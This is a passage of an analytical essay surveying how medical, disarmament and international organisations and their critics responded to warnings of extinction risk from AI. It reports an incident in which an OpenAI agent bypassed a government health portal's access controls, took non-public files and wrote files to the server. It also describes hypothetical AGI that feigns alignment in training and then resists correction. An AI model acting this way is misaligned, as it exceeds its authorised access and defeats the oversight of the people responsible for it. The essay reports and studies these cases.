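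This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the demand for a firewall, which can't work if nobody can keep AI out. It also leaves part of the 2023 analysis unanswered, because abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the danger of an automated launch, but a self-improving AGI might still harm people by other means. This doesn't necessarily mean Mitchell has changed position since 2023, as the chair of an anti-nuclear federation naturally focuses on nuclear weapons. As an institution, IPPNW has endorsed the claim that AI makes nuclear war more likely.

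### Richard Armitage on the neglect of AGI

Richard Armitage, a British general practitioner with an honorary post at the University of Nottingham, thinks the medical profession has badly neglected AGI. In a May 2025 essay, *Artificial general intelligence*, Armitage (2025) complained that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threat AGI posed to public health and human survival. That September, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, Armitage (2025) wrote more cautiously that "very little" had appeared on the subject in the medical literature. The second claim is fairer, because Federspiel and colleagues had covered the subject two years earlier. Both claims are impressions from Armitage's own reading, not findings from a systematic literature search.

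The September paper divides the danger into misuse and misalignment. Under misuse, Armitage lists cyberattacks on hospital records and monitoring equipment, false health information that turns people against vaccination, and help with biological and other weapons. The paper illustrates misalignment with medical examples. An AGI with the goal of improving maternal health might sterilise women by force, since women who never become pregnant cannot die in childbirth, and one with the goal of controlling infection might quarantine everybody.

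The obvious objection to these memorable examples is that a system clever enough to run a health service would surely be able to tell that nobody wanted forced sterilisation, as current chatbots already can. Those who worry about alignment reply that training might teach a system what people want without reliably making it act accordingly. Armitage's next point is closer to this reply. A misaligned AGI might appear aligned during training and then resist correction, so that people lose control of it. Extinction might follow because the system killed people deliberately, took the resources they needed or destroyed them as a side effect of something else.

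This account of extinction is much more explicit than the one in the 2023 analysis. Armitage still called AGI hypothetical and described the AI systems of 2025 as "narrow", meaning unable to carry knowledge from one field to another. That was already a doubtful description of chatbots that could write code and pass medical examinations, and it made the danger seem more distant than it was.

Armitage proposed that health professionals form a coalition modelled on IPPNW. Members would study the health effects of AI as rigorously as IPPNW had studied those of nuclear weapons, and explain them to politicians and the public. Doctors would be useful because people trust them, they are used to explaining uncertain risks, and they have professional contacts in many countries.

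### Physicians for AI Safety

A year later Armitage and two co-founders launched Physicians for AI Safety. Deaton's article *Physicians For AI Safety* (2026), on the website Blog for Iowa, reproduces a letter in which Armitage invites another doctor to sign the group's statement. Signatories agree that "preventing severe harm from AI should be a global priority", and the sentence also mentions pandemics and nuclear war, as the extinction statement did.

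Armitage said the founders had kept the sentence "deliberately brief" so that doctors could sign it "without endorsing any particular forecast or policy". The founders hoped to show that many physicians regarded advanced AI as a threat to public health, and to make it easier for others in the profession to speak. Dan Hendrycks had kept the 2023 sentence short for much the same reason, but it named extinction, while the doctors' sentence refers only to "severe harm". That term covers an epidemic that somebody starts with AI's help, a cyberattack that closes hospitals and perhaps a badly designed diagnostic tool, so a doctor who thinks extinction is science fiction could still sign.

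Armitage does not think so, and has described three ways an AGI might kill everyone. The letter doesn't explain its milder wording. The founders probably chose it to attract colleagues who would not sign a warning about extinction, so a long list of signatures would be weak evidence of how many doctors share Armitage's fear.

The letter also mentions a recent incident, which the Australian prime minister disclosed on 24 September. An OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had bypassed the access controls of a government health data portal, taken non-public files and written its own files to the server. OpenAI noticed only weeks later. Armitage concluded that AI systems "their developers cannot reliably control" could now reach health infrastructure. The incident supports that conclusion and gives doctors a professional reason to care about whether AI can be controlled. But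 it is far from showing that AI could end humanity, so "severe harm" suits an appeal that starts from such an incident better than "extinction" would.

Armitage gave no total for the signatures and named no institution that backed the group. The statement is open to physicians, residents and medical students in any country, so an association has no obvious way to join, as with the two lists of 2023. The letter names only one signatory, Ira Helfand. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group, lists Helfand as a member of IPPNW's board (PSR, 2025). The signature is therefore another personal link between the anti-nuclear movement and the warnings about AI, but it does not commit IPPNW.

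### The statement of six American organisations

Deaton also writes that Physicians for AI Safety made its statement "with six prominent physician organizations", almost certainly confusing two texts that appeared within days of each other. If the claim were true, the largest medical bodies in the United States would have endorsed a statement closely related to the extinction statement.

The six organisations issued their own statement, *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (American College of Physicians, 2026), dated 1 October. They are the American College of Physicians, the AMA, the American College of Surgeons, and the national bodies for family doctors, paediatricians, and obstetricians and gynaecologists. Physicians for AI Safety is not among them. Armitage's letter does not mention the six organisations, although their support would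 have been a strong argument to put to a hesitant colleague.

The organisations were also addressing a different subject, AI tools for doctors. On 29 September the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit in Washington that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He added that, according to Sam Altman, it would now be malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe without checking with AI. According to Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, the organisations replied on 30 September that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They also wrote, "We need to move carefully, and we need to get this right." Out of context, that could pass for a warning about superintelligence, but the passages Littrell quotes contain nothing about catastrophic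 risk.

### What the associations have adopted

The World Medical Association (WMA) brings together national associations of doctors. Its general assembly adopted the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* in Porto in October 2025, the same month as the superintelligence statement. The WMA statement covers bias, privacy, legal liability, the environmental impact of AI and the danger that hospitals will use AI to monitor their own doctors. It does not mention extinction or any other catastrophe outside the clinic. An appendix defines narrow AI, generative AI and several other terms, but not AGI.

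The delegates did demand human control. Under a principle they call "physician-in-the-loop", a licensed physician must review AI outputs and keep "final authority" over them before they affect a patient's care. The delegates also recognised that this authority could become nominal, since doctors who leave a task to AI for years may lose the skill to notice its mistakes. The association therefore wants doctors to practise the task and have procedures for working when the system fails. People who worry about superintelligence fear a similar gradual dependence across a whole society, whereas the delegates addressed it in hospitals, where a doctor can still take over.

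The AMA has taken the same approach. Awesome Capital's blog post *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports that the AMA's House of Delegates passed a resolution in June requiring its leaders to press for laws to keep AI tools "at the direction of the treating physician". In August the association published proposals on legal responsibility, which *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability* presents as a way to protect patients. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes another AMA framework from that month, on the work that should remain with doctors. All three concern patient care, and the AMA does not appear to have a policy on catastrophic risk from AI.

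| Text | Who stands behind it | Danger to humanity | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Global Health* analysis, May 2023 | Five individual authors | An existential threat from self-improving AGI | A moratorium on such AGI until regulation is in place |
| Nagasaki Declaration, October 2025 | IPPNW, through its council | Nuclear war and climate change, with AI as an aggravating factor | Abolition of nuclear weapons |
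| World Medical Association statement, October 2025 | Its general assembly | No mention | A physician's final authority over AI in patient care |
| Physicians for AI Safety, September 2026 | Individual doctors and medical students | "Severe harm" | Global priority for prevention |
| Joint statement, October 2026 | Six American organisations | None in the published quotations | Respect for physicians' judgement |

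### Prevention and patient care

The main medical reason for acting on threats to humanity is that doctors "must prevent what we cannot cure", as the Nagasaki Declaration puts it. After a nuclear war, there would be too few hospitals left to treat the survivors. If AI might kill everyone, the same reasoning applies, and even a small chance would matter. Federspiel and colleagues themselves compared AI to nuclear weapons in the 1980s, according to Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023). Doctors also have an encouraging precedent. Muller recalled that the world had over 60,000 nuclear weapons in 1980 and has about 12,000 today, and gave part of the credit to the popular movement that IPPNW had helped to create.

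Precaution is also normal in medicine. The World Medical Association wants developers to prove that a clinical AI system works in real conditions before hospitals adopt it widely. The moratorium that Federspiel and colleagues proposed would extend this rule to AGI by making developers wait until safeguards exist. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool on a limited number of patients while doctors check the results, but a trial of a self-improving system might not stay limited. This is a good argument for caution, but it also means that supporters of a moratorium need to explain what evidence would justify ending it.

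The comparison with nuclear war is weaker on medical evidence. Doctors had treated people with burns and radiation sickness from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and IPPNW calls the evidence on the effects of nuclear war "irrefutable". Doctors have no patients from whom to learn about superintelligence. They can speak with authority about an artificial epidemic, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* considers a lethal biological weapon in the hands of a "rogue actor" more plausible than a self-aware AI that surpasses human intelligence. Whether training leaves an AI system with dangerous goals is a question for computer scientists. Armitage would have AI researchers study alignment and doctors explain what failure would do to people's health.

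Medical associations have more immediate duties to their members, who treat patients, pay for insurance and are held responsible for mistakes. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians that Littrell cites, 81% said they used AI professionally and 85% wanted a say in how their practice adopted it. They also wanted clear rules on liability. A warning about human extinction would not help with any of this, and some members might question why their association was taking a position on computer science.

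The associations are also defending doctors against the claim that AI is already better at their work. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI would probably do better alone than with a doctor at many cognitive tasks, such as diagnosis. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that medicine is "an art" and that AI tools "augment" it. An association that stresses AI's limits in the consulting room would find it awkward to warn in the same campaign that AI might soon outperform everyone at almost everything. The two positions are compatible, because today's tools may need a doctor's supervision even if future systems escape it.

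A mandate centred on patients does not fully explain the silence, however, because the AMA and the World Medical Association have both treated human survival as a medical matter before. In 1981 the AMA adopted a policy recognising the "catastrophic dangers to all life" from nuclear war, and it later supported eliminating nuclear weapons and "other weapons of mass and indiscriminate destruction" (policies reprinted in American Medical Association, 2024). IPPNW thanks the World Medical Association for treating the abolition of nuclear weapons as a priority.

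The AMA's 1981 policy came 36 years after Hiroshima, when the existence and effects of nuclear weapons were beyond doubt. Medical associations have had just over three years to consider the extinction statement, which concerns a machine nobody has built yet, so their silence so far is only weak evidence that they reject the idea. They could also act on part of the danger without settling the argument about superintelligence, since the AMA's opposition to weapons of mass destruction already covers pathogens designed with AI.

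## Disarmament groups, former leaders and international organisations

Groups already working on threats to humanity took up the warning about AI sooner than most churches, unions and medical associations, but many linked it to those other threats. The Elders called AI an existential threat within about a day of the extinction statement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, treats AI mainly as something that makes nuclear war, pandemics and disinformation worse. The heads of the UN and the European Commission cited the warning in 2023, but their institutions do not appear to have adopted it. In July 2026, Nobel laureates meeting at Castel Gandolfo called for steps towards slowing the most advanced AI development, in a declaration largely about nuclear weapons.

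### The Elders and Mary Robinson

The Elders, a group that Nelson Mandela founded, met in South Korea shortly before publishing their first statement on AI, according to the Connaught Telegraph's *Members of The Elders to discuss risks to global security* (2023). Mary Robinson, then the group's chair, later dated the statement to May 2023. The Elders' statement refers to the extinction statement of 30 May, so they must have published it on 30 or 31 May.

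The Elders wrote that, without proper global regulation, the speed of progress in AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". The claim is in the group's own statement, above the names of 11 members, so it is an institutional endorsement of the strongest grade. However, they never used the word "extinction", even when they mentioned the statement of 30 May, which they described as identifying AI as a "societal-scale risk". Their examples of catastrophe were an accidental nuclear launch and a bio-engineered pandemic, neither of which requires a machine with its own goals. They came closer to the alignment problem when they noted with alarm that the heads of AI companies admitted to creating systems nobody fully understood.

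Robinson's reasons were political. She thought the world was at a turning point "comparable to the advent of the nuclear age in 1945", and that the decisions ahead were moral ones affecting everyone. A year later she complained that private companies were making most of those decisions "without significant checks and balances", and that the commitments from an AI summit in Seoul were only voluntary. She called "ungoverned AI" an existential risk to humanity.

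The word "ungoverned" helps explain why former heads of state accepted the idea so quickly. If the danger comes from a lack of governance, they know the remedy from experience and don't need to judge how training shapes a machine's goals. The Elders wanted one or more countries to ask the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. But governance might not be enough if nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. Robinson personally signed the 2025 call for a conditional ban, which suggests she came to take that possibility seriously.

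The Elders' wording has varied since 2023. *Long-view leadership on existential threats*, the Future of Life Institute's joint letter of February 2024, said its signatories did "not yet know how significant" the emerging risks from AI would be. In October 2024, The Elders repeated the claim of an existential threat almost word for word and added that AI also brought "more immediate risks".

Five Elders signed a call to action with AI researchers in March 2026, when Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, was chair. Africa Science News' *Mandela’s Legacy in Action* describes it as a London call on the "AI crisis". The text, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, says that biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic" but does not use the word "existential". It gives as much space to surveillance, discrimination and the water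 and electricity that data centres use as to those risks. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it alongside Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman, known for critical work on AI's social effects, so the wording had to suit people who disagree about extinction.

Only some of the members signed that text, and it does not withdraw the 2023 statement. But The Elders' page on their current AI programme gives "AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons" as its examples of existential threats. They still regard AI as a danger to all of humanity, but they now attribute that danger mostly to how people might use it.

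### The Doomsday Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists who had helped develop the atomic bomb founded the magazine Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Since 1947 it has also kept the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for a global catastrophe. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the time each year, so the accompanying statement is the best evidence of the organisation's position.

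Rachel Bronson, the Bulletin's president in 2023, signed the pause letter in a personal capacity. Six months later she told the Future of Life Institute that AI was facing a moment like the one that had led to the Bulletin's founding, because "its creators are sounding an alarm". Others at the magazine were less convinced. Writing in the Bulletin on the day the extinction statement came out, Goudarzi (2023) called some of the fears "science fictionish" and asked why companies kept improving a technology they found so frightening. Goudarzi also argued that language models "aren't very good at innovating", a fair criticism in 2023 but hard to defend now.

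The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board set the Doomsday Clock at 90 seconds to midnight in January 2023, largely because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023) refers only to "disruptive technology" in general. A year later, in *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board acknowledged that some respected experts feared existential risks from AI, but called the point "highly contested" and noted the objection that such talk distracts from present harms.

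The board also made its own argument that AI can do physical harm only through a link to devices that change the physical world. If somebody connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, humanity would be in existential danger, but the danger "would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". On this view, people create the risk through "bad human decisions" about what AI may control and can avoid it by making better ones.

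Software does need some means of causing harm, but that is less reassuring for systems that act through the internet, because they can find links that nobody meant to give them, as the OpenAI agent did in the Australian health data portal. A capable system might also persuade or pay people to act for it. Calling the weapons the real threat also doesn't show that the AI would be safe, since a person who fired them would still be dangerous.

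In January 2025 the board moved the Clock to 89 seconds to midnight. The press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), has "closest ever to human extinction" in its headline, but the phrase refers to all the threats together. Herb Lin, the board member who discussed AI, asked how far machines should support decisions about nuclear weapons, even if a human always makes the final one. He also worried about autonomous weapons and disinformation.

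The board went a little further in 2026, when it set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" with nuclear war and climate change among "apocalyptic dangers". The board feared that AI could help people design pathogens "to which humans have no effective defenses". The Bulletin's longer *Disruptive technologies* (2026) warns that leaders might depend too heavily on systems they cannot inspect when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The board did not discuss superintelligence or a system that resists its operators. It recommended limits on AI in weapons and biology but did not recommend a pause in development.

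The board was cautious about claims of AI risk, but it was willing to warn about technology that does not exist yet. In the same statement it described mirror life, cells built from mirror images of natural molecules, as "a potentially existential threat to all life on Earth". Nobody has made such a cell, and the board wanted countries to make sure that nobody does. Scientists from nine countries had agreed on that danger and could describe how a mirror cell might spread through ecosystems. The board probably found the argument that humans could lose control of AI less settled, which would explain why it endorsed only the claim that AI aggravates other threats.

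### The UN, the European Commission and the Red Cross

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in 2023 that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He said that leaders who failed to act would neglect their duty to present and future generations. Guterres relied on the creators' authority instead of offering his own forecast, but he clearly wanted governments to treat the warning as credible enough to act on.

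A secretary-general cannot bind the UN's members, whose later agreements were about how to govern AI. At the Summit of the Future in 2024, the members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which led to plans for an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. A government can support both without believing that AI might kill everyone. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that world leaders at the UN had called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Those leaders spoke for their own countries, and the General Assembly does not appear to have adopted the extinction claim.

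Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the extinction statement more directly. In her State of the Union speech in September 2023, she told the European Parliament not to underestimate "the very real threats" from AI, then quoted the statement in full. ANSA (2023) reported that she then proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, similar to the UN's climate panel.

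Von der Leyen came close to endorsing the sentence on the Commission's behalf when she quoted it with approval in a formal address, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted the extinction claim as policy. The European Union's main response was a law, the AI Act, which sets rules for companies. The Bulletin's board noted in 2026 that the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken some of those rules.

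The International Committee of the Red Cross seems to have limited its work on AI to weapons, which fits its role of limiting suffering in war. It co-sponsored the September 2026 forum on autonomous weapons, and the other sponsors included six governments and The Elders. Its part in the forum is evidence that it supports human control of such weapons, but not that it endorsed AI extinction risk.

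### The Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo

The Castel Gandolfo meeting grew out of one on nuclear war at the University of Chicago in July 2025. About 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts organised it, and the Bulletin was among the hosts, according to *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) by Pugwash, an international network of scientists that works on nuclear disarmament. The participants wanted people to control any AI-linked chain of decisions about using nuclear weapons. They also thought AI could help by improving the monitoring of nuclear tests, the University of Chicago reported.

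IPPNW and the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War initiated the second meeting, which the Vatican hosted from 14 to 16 July 2026. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts more than 200 participants, including 30 laureates and laureate organisations. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that religious leaders and nuclear specialists met AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

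The participants adopted the Rome Declaration, formally the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). More than a dozen laureates signed it in Rome on the last day (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). They wanted no automated system ever to make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and they wanted a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Mares, in *Nobel laureates call pope’s encyclical a ‘clarion call’*, described this as a treaty banning AI from launch systems, but a treaty against "reckless" integration could still allow uses that governments consider careful. IPPNW's demand for a permanent firewall is stricter.

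Two other demands concern AI itself. The participants wanted no organisation to start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless somebody could monitor the process and halt it. They also asked governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI development through shared checks and evaluations. This is weaker than a call for an immediate slowdown, because it covers only the means of carrying one out. Both demands make most sense as precautions against AI that people can no longer control, since neither would do much to prevent a false alarm in a missile bunker.

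The participants did not explain that fear in the preamble, where they described AI as a danger because it shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, helps with cyberattacks, spreads false information and sharpens rivalry between nuclear powers. They later treated AI as a threat in its own right by referring to "nuclear weapons, ungoverned AI, and other existential threats", and they ended by saying that human survival was at stake. But they mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction by AI. The meeting was therefore mainly about AI and nuclear weapons, though a smaller set of its demands came from the debate about losing control of AI.

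Pugwash, an organising partner, describes the meeting's purpose in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) as addressing how AI and nuclear weapons together "create new existential risks". Its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, told the meeting that AI without effective governance could "magnify global risks". She described AI as magnifying risks, not as a risk in itself, so Pugwash has endorsed the combined danger but has not clearly endorsed the risk of extinction from AI alone.

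Santos spoke there for The Elders and signed the declaration, as did another Elder, the physician Denis Mukwege. In *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*, Santos fears a loss of control over nuclear weapons as leaders come to rely on AI for advice. Santos had also helped announce the Doomsday Clock in 2025, and Daniel Holz, who chairs the Bulletin's board, presented the declaration to the press in Rome. "AI is a technology we do not understand", Holz said. People from these groups appear at each other's events, so the groups' support is less independent than a list of their names would suggest.

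| Body | Closest it came to the claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Elders | Statement of May 2023 that AI, without proper regulation, is an existential threat | Institutional endorsement of existential risk, without the word "extinction" |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Clock statement of 2026 that lists AI among "apocalyptic dangers" | Institutional endorsement of AI as an aggravating factor |
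| Pugwash | Account of the 2026 meeting | Institutional endorsement of the danger from AI and nuclear weapons combined |
| UN | Guterres's remarks in 2023 | A leader's use of the warning |
| European Commission | Von der Leyen's speech in 2023 | A leader's approving quotation |
| Red Cross | Forum on autonomous weapons in 2026 | Human control of weapons only |

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

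Bronson, Robinson and Hallberg all compared AI with the start of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks did too in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, where he likened the extinction statement to the atomic scientists' warnings and quoted Oppenheimer. The comparison gives a disarmament group a reason to get involved early. The participants at Castel Gandolfo wrote "We failed" about the world's earlier chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons, and they did not want to miss such a chance again.

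Part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is sound. A nuclear war would kill people in countries that had no part in it, and so would an AI system that nobody could stop. A government can't protect its citizens from either danger by restraining only itself, which is the usual reason for a treaty. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. The Elders proposed something similar when they asked for international safety rules and for AI's benefits to reach poorer countries.

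Inspections would be harder for AI, however. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium because these materials are scarce and difficult to produce in secret. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large computing facilities companies use for training, and inspectors could probably find most of them. But anyone who obtains a finished AI system can copy it like any other file, so inspectors who arrived after training could do much less to stop it from spreading.

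The atomic scientists' warnings have a parallel in AI, but the timing and motives differ. The Bulletin's founders had already built the bomb, whereas many of those who warn about AI are still building it, and some run the companies that sell it. Less than two weeks after the Rome Declaration, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that research, a request Clarke found vague. Their inside knowledge of the technology is a good reason to listen to them, but Goudarzi's question about why they keep building it applies to them more than it did to the Bulletin's founders.

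A government that signs a nuclear arms treaty owns the weapons it promises to limit. But private companies develop the most advanced AI, so a government would have to control them before it could keep a similar promise, and many of their products have uses that warheads don't. Robinson's complaint about private decision-making concerned this problem, which copying the nuclear treaties would not solve by itself.

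Deterrence may not carry over to AI either. A leader who expects a nuclear attack to bring retaliation has a strong reason not to launch one. A company or country racing to build superintelligence usually expects to benefit, and will hold back only if it believes the machine might destroy the winner too. Warnings about extinction therefore have to discourage the race in the way that fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack.

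That belief is harder to create for AI because experts disagree about whether a system would ever acquire dangerous goals and escape correction. People also disagree about how likely a nuclear war is, but nobody doubts that the bombs would work. Even a modest chance of an AI catastrophe would justify precautions, as it does for mirror life. But a treaty needs the agreement of governments that would give up something valuable, and a government that thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to sign.

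AI has also not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Even after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, countries took until 1968 to conclude the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Santos told the laureates that nuclear arsenals were beginning to grow again. A smaller AI accident might persuade governments to act, but people might not survive the first complete loss of control, so governments can't count on learning from a disaster. To act in time, they will have to rely on tests, minor incidents and arguments, which most of them did not do with the bomb.

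## Groups that rejected the extinction warning

The firmest public rejections of the extinction warning came from AI researchers. Among institutions outside the tech industry, the journal *Nature* came closest to rejecting it outright, in 2023, while consumer and civil-rights groups usually wrote about other dangers and did not address extinction. Critics argued that the warning distracts from present harms, serves the AI companies and comes from a narrow ideological movement. Survey experiments have found little sign that the warning makes the public care less about present harms, but nobody appears to have run a comparable test on lawmakers. Meredith Whittaker, one of the best-known critics, signed the Pro-Human Declaration in 2026, as did Public Citizen and Common Cause, but none of them appears to have changed position on extinction to do so.

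### The reply from DAIR

In its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of large language models. The title compares these models to parrots, which repeat language without understanding it. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a formal reply objecting to the letter on 31 March 2023, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google, put the reply on its website.

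The four wrote, as quoted in Popular Science, that the harms of "so-called AI" were "real and present" and followed from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. On this view, it is a mistake to ask what an AI system might decide to do, because the decisions that matter are made by the companies that build it and the people who use it. They also linked fear of powerful digital minds to longtermism, the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is a key moral priority, and complained that longtermists ignore the damage AI already does.

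Mitchell had made a similar complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". DAIR recirculated the reply on 30 May, when the extinction statement came out. Dylan Baker, one of its research engineers, called the new statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

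The four rejected the warning because they thought extinction too hypothetical to guide regulation, though they did not try to prove it impossible. DAIR published their reply and later promoted it again, so it is close to an institutional position. But the four study AI and language, and Mitchell worked for the AI company Hugging Face, so their reply is part of a dispute within the field and weak evidence of what outsiders thought.

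### Other refusals from within computing

In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a group of AI researchers disputed the warning on factual grounds, calling extinction from a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". They thought a superintelligent system would run into many physical limits, and that researchers would have several natural checkpoints at which to reduce the danger by solving more ordinary problems. This argument is reassuring only if faults show up while people can still correct them, and people who fear extinction are least confident of that.

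*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) replied to the extinction statement on the day of its release. It argues that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. This view is compatible with expecting AI to become extremely powerful, since a powerful tool makes its owners more dangerous.

The British Computer Society, the UK's chartered professional body for IT, also rejected the warning. In July 2023 it organised an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, which called AI a force for good and not an existential threat to humanity. Unlike DAIR's researchers, who thought AI companies were already doing serious harm, the signatories expected good results if competent professionals did the work. They asked for professional and technical standards, which fits the society's role in certifying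 IT professionals. This is one of the clearest institutional rejections because the society put its own name to the campaign, but it came from within the computing profession.

### *Nature*, Data & Society and the civil-rights groups

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial with the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The editors also suggested that the warning drew attention away from the real issues, like a magician's sleight of hand. An editorial states the journal's own view, so this is an institutional rejection from outside the industry. The editors had spoken to academic critics and were endorsing views already in circulation.

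Data & Society, an American research institute that studies the social effects of technology, was also hostile to the warning. Its director of research, Burrell, wrote in *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future* that powerful tech figures were telling the public that "the power resides in the machine". Burrell thought this hid the wealth and power they stood to gain. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, the executive director, Haven (2023), told a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" that the institute works through empirical research and engagement with policy and the media. Empirical researchers can interview a worker dismissed by an algorithm, but they have no comparable way to study a catastrophe that has not happened.

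Civil-rights groups have mostly been silent on extinction risk. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 American organisations, wrote to a commission of House Democrats on 16 July with 29 other groups, including the National Consumer Law Center and the digital-rights groups Access Now and Fight for the Future. They described software that had recommended that landlords exclude qualified Black and Latino renters, and software that had wrongly ended disabled people's benefits, but did not mention extinction.

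Their central demand was "disparate impact" liability, which lets people sue over a discriminatory result without proving that anyone intended it. Intent is very hard to prove when a company can say it did not know how its system reached a decision. The groups also asked for independent audits, data protection and retraining for workers who lose their jobs. The threat of lawsuits may make developers more careful about all kinds of harm, but lawsuits cannot help anyone after an extinction. The coalition was writing about injuries that its members' constituents already suffer, and its silence on extinction is not a rejection of the warning. The closest that a broad group of outside institutions has come to rejecting it is the 2023 letter to Rishi Sunak, whose signatories dismissed existential risks as remote.

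### The argument from distraction

Critics who call the warning a distraction argue that lawmakers and journalists can deal with only a limited number of subjects, and that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms rather than from unrelated subjects. They say present harms deserve the attention more because they are certain. Everyone accepts that attention is limited, but people disagree about which subjects lose attention and whether certainty should decide what comes first.

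Supporters of the warning usually reply that society can deal with both present harms and extinction risk. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told *Popular Science* that it would be reckless to prioritise only present harms and also reckless to ignore them. Brauner and Chan (2023) made the same case to readers of *Time* in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. This answers critics who want people to stop discussing extinction, but a regulator with a small staff still has to decide what to do first.

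Price, a Cambridge philosopher, disputed the idea that harms that are certain must come first. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggested this as a very crude upper limit for the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. A critic would therefore have to be almost completely sure that the danger was unreal to dismiss it, and *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise to be that sure. Price's cautionary example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers at Thiokol, which supplied its rocket seals, overruled their own engineers under pressure from NASA officials. NASA's management aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one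 in 100.

A familiar objection, Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then demand attention by describing a large enough disaster, however improbable. Price answered that the probabilities experts claim for AI are far from tiny. Critics do not accept those estimates, but they would need a strong argument to lower them to one in ten million. Price's principle is a good reason not to dismiss extinction risk, but it does not help a government divide its time between that risk and biased software, or show whether talking about one reduces concern about the other.

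### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance so that readers could check whether they had reported only convenient results. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a service that recruits people for research, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

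One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause existential risks and immediate harms, the likelihood of each within ten years, and the size of the impact if it happened, though only the June experiment included all three ratings.

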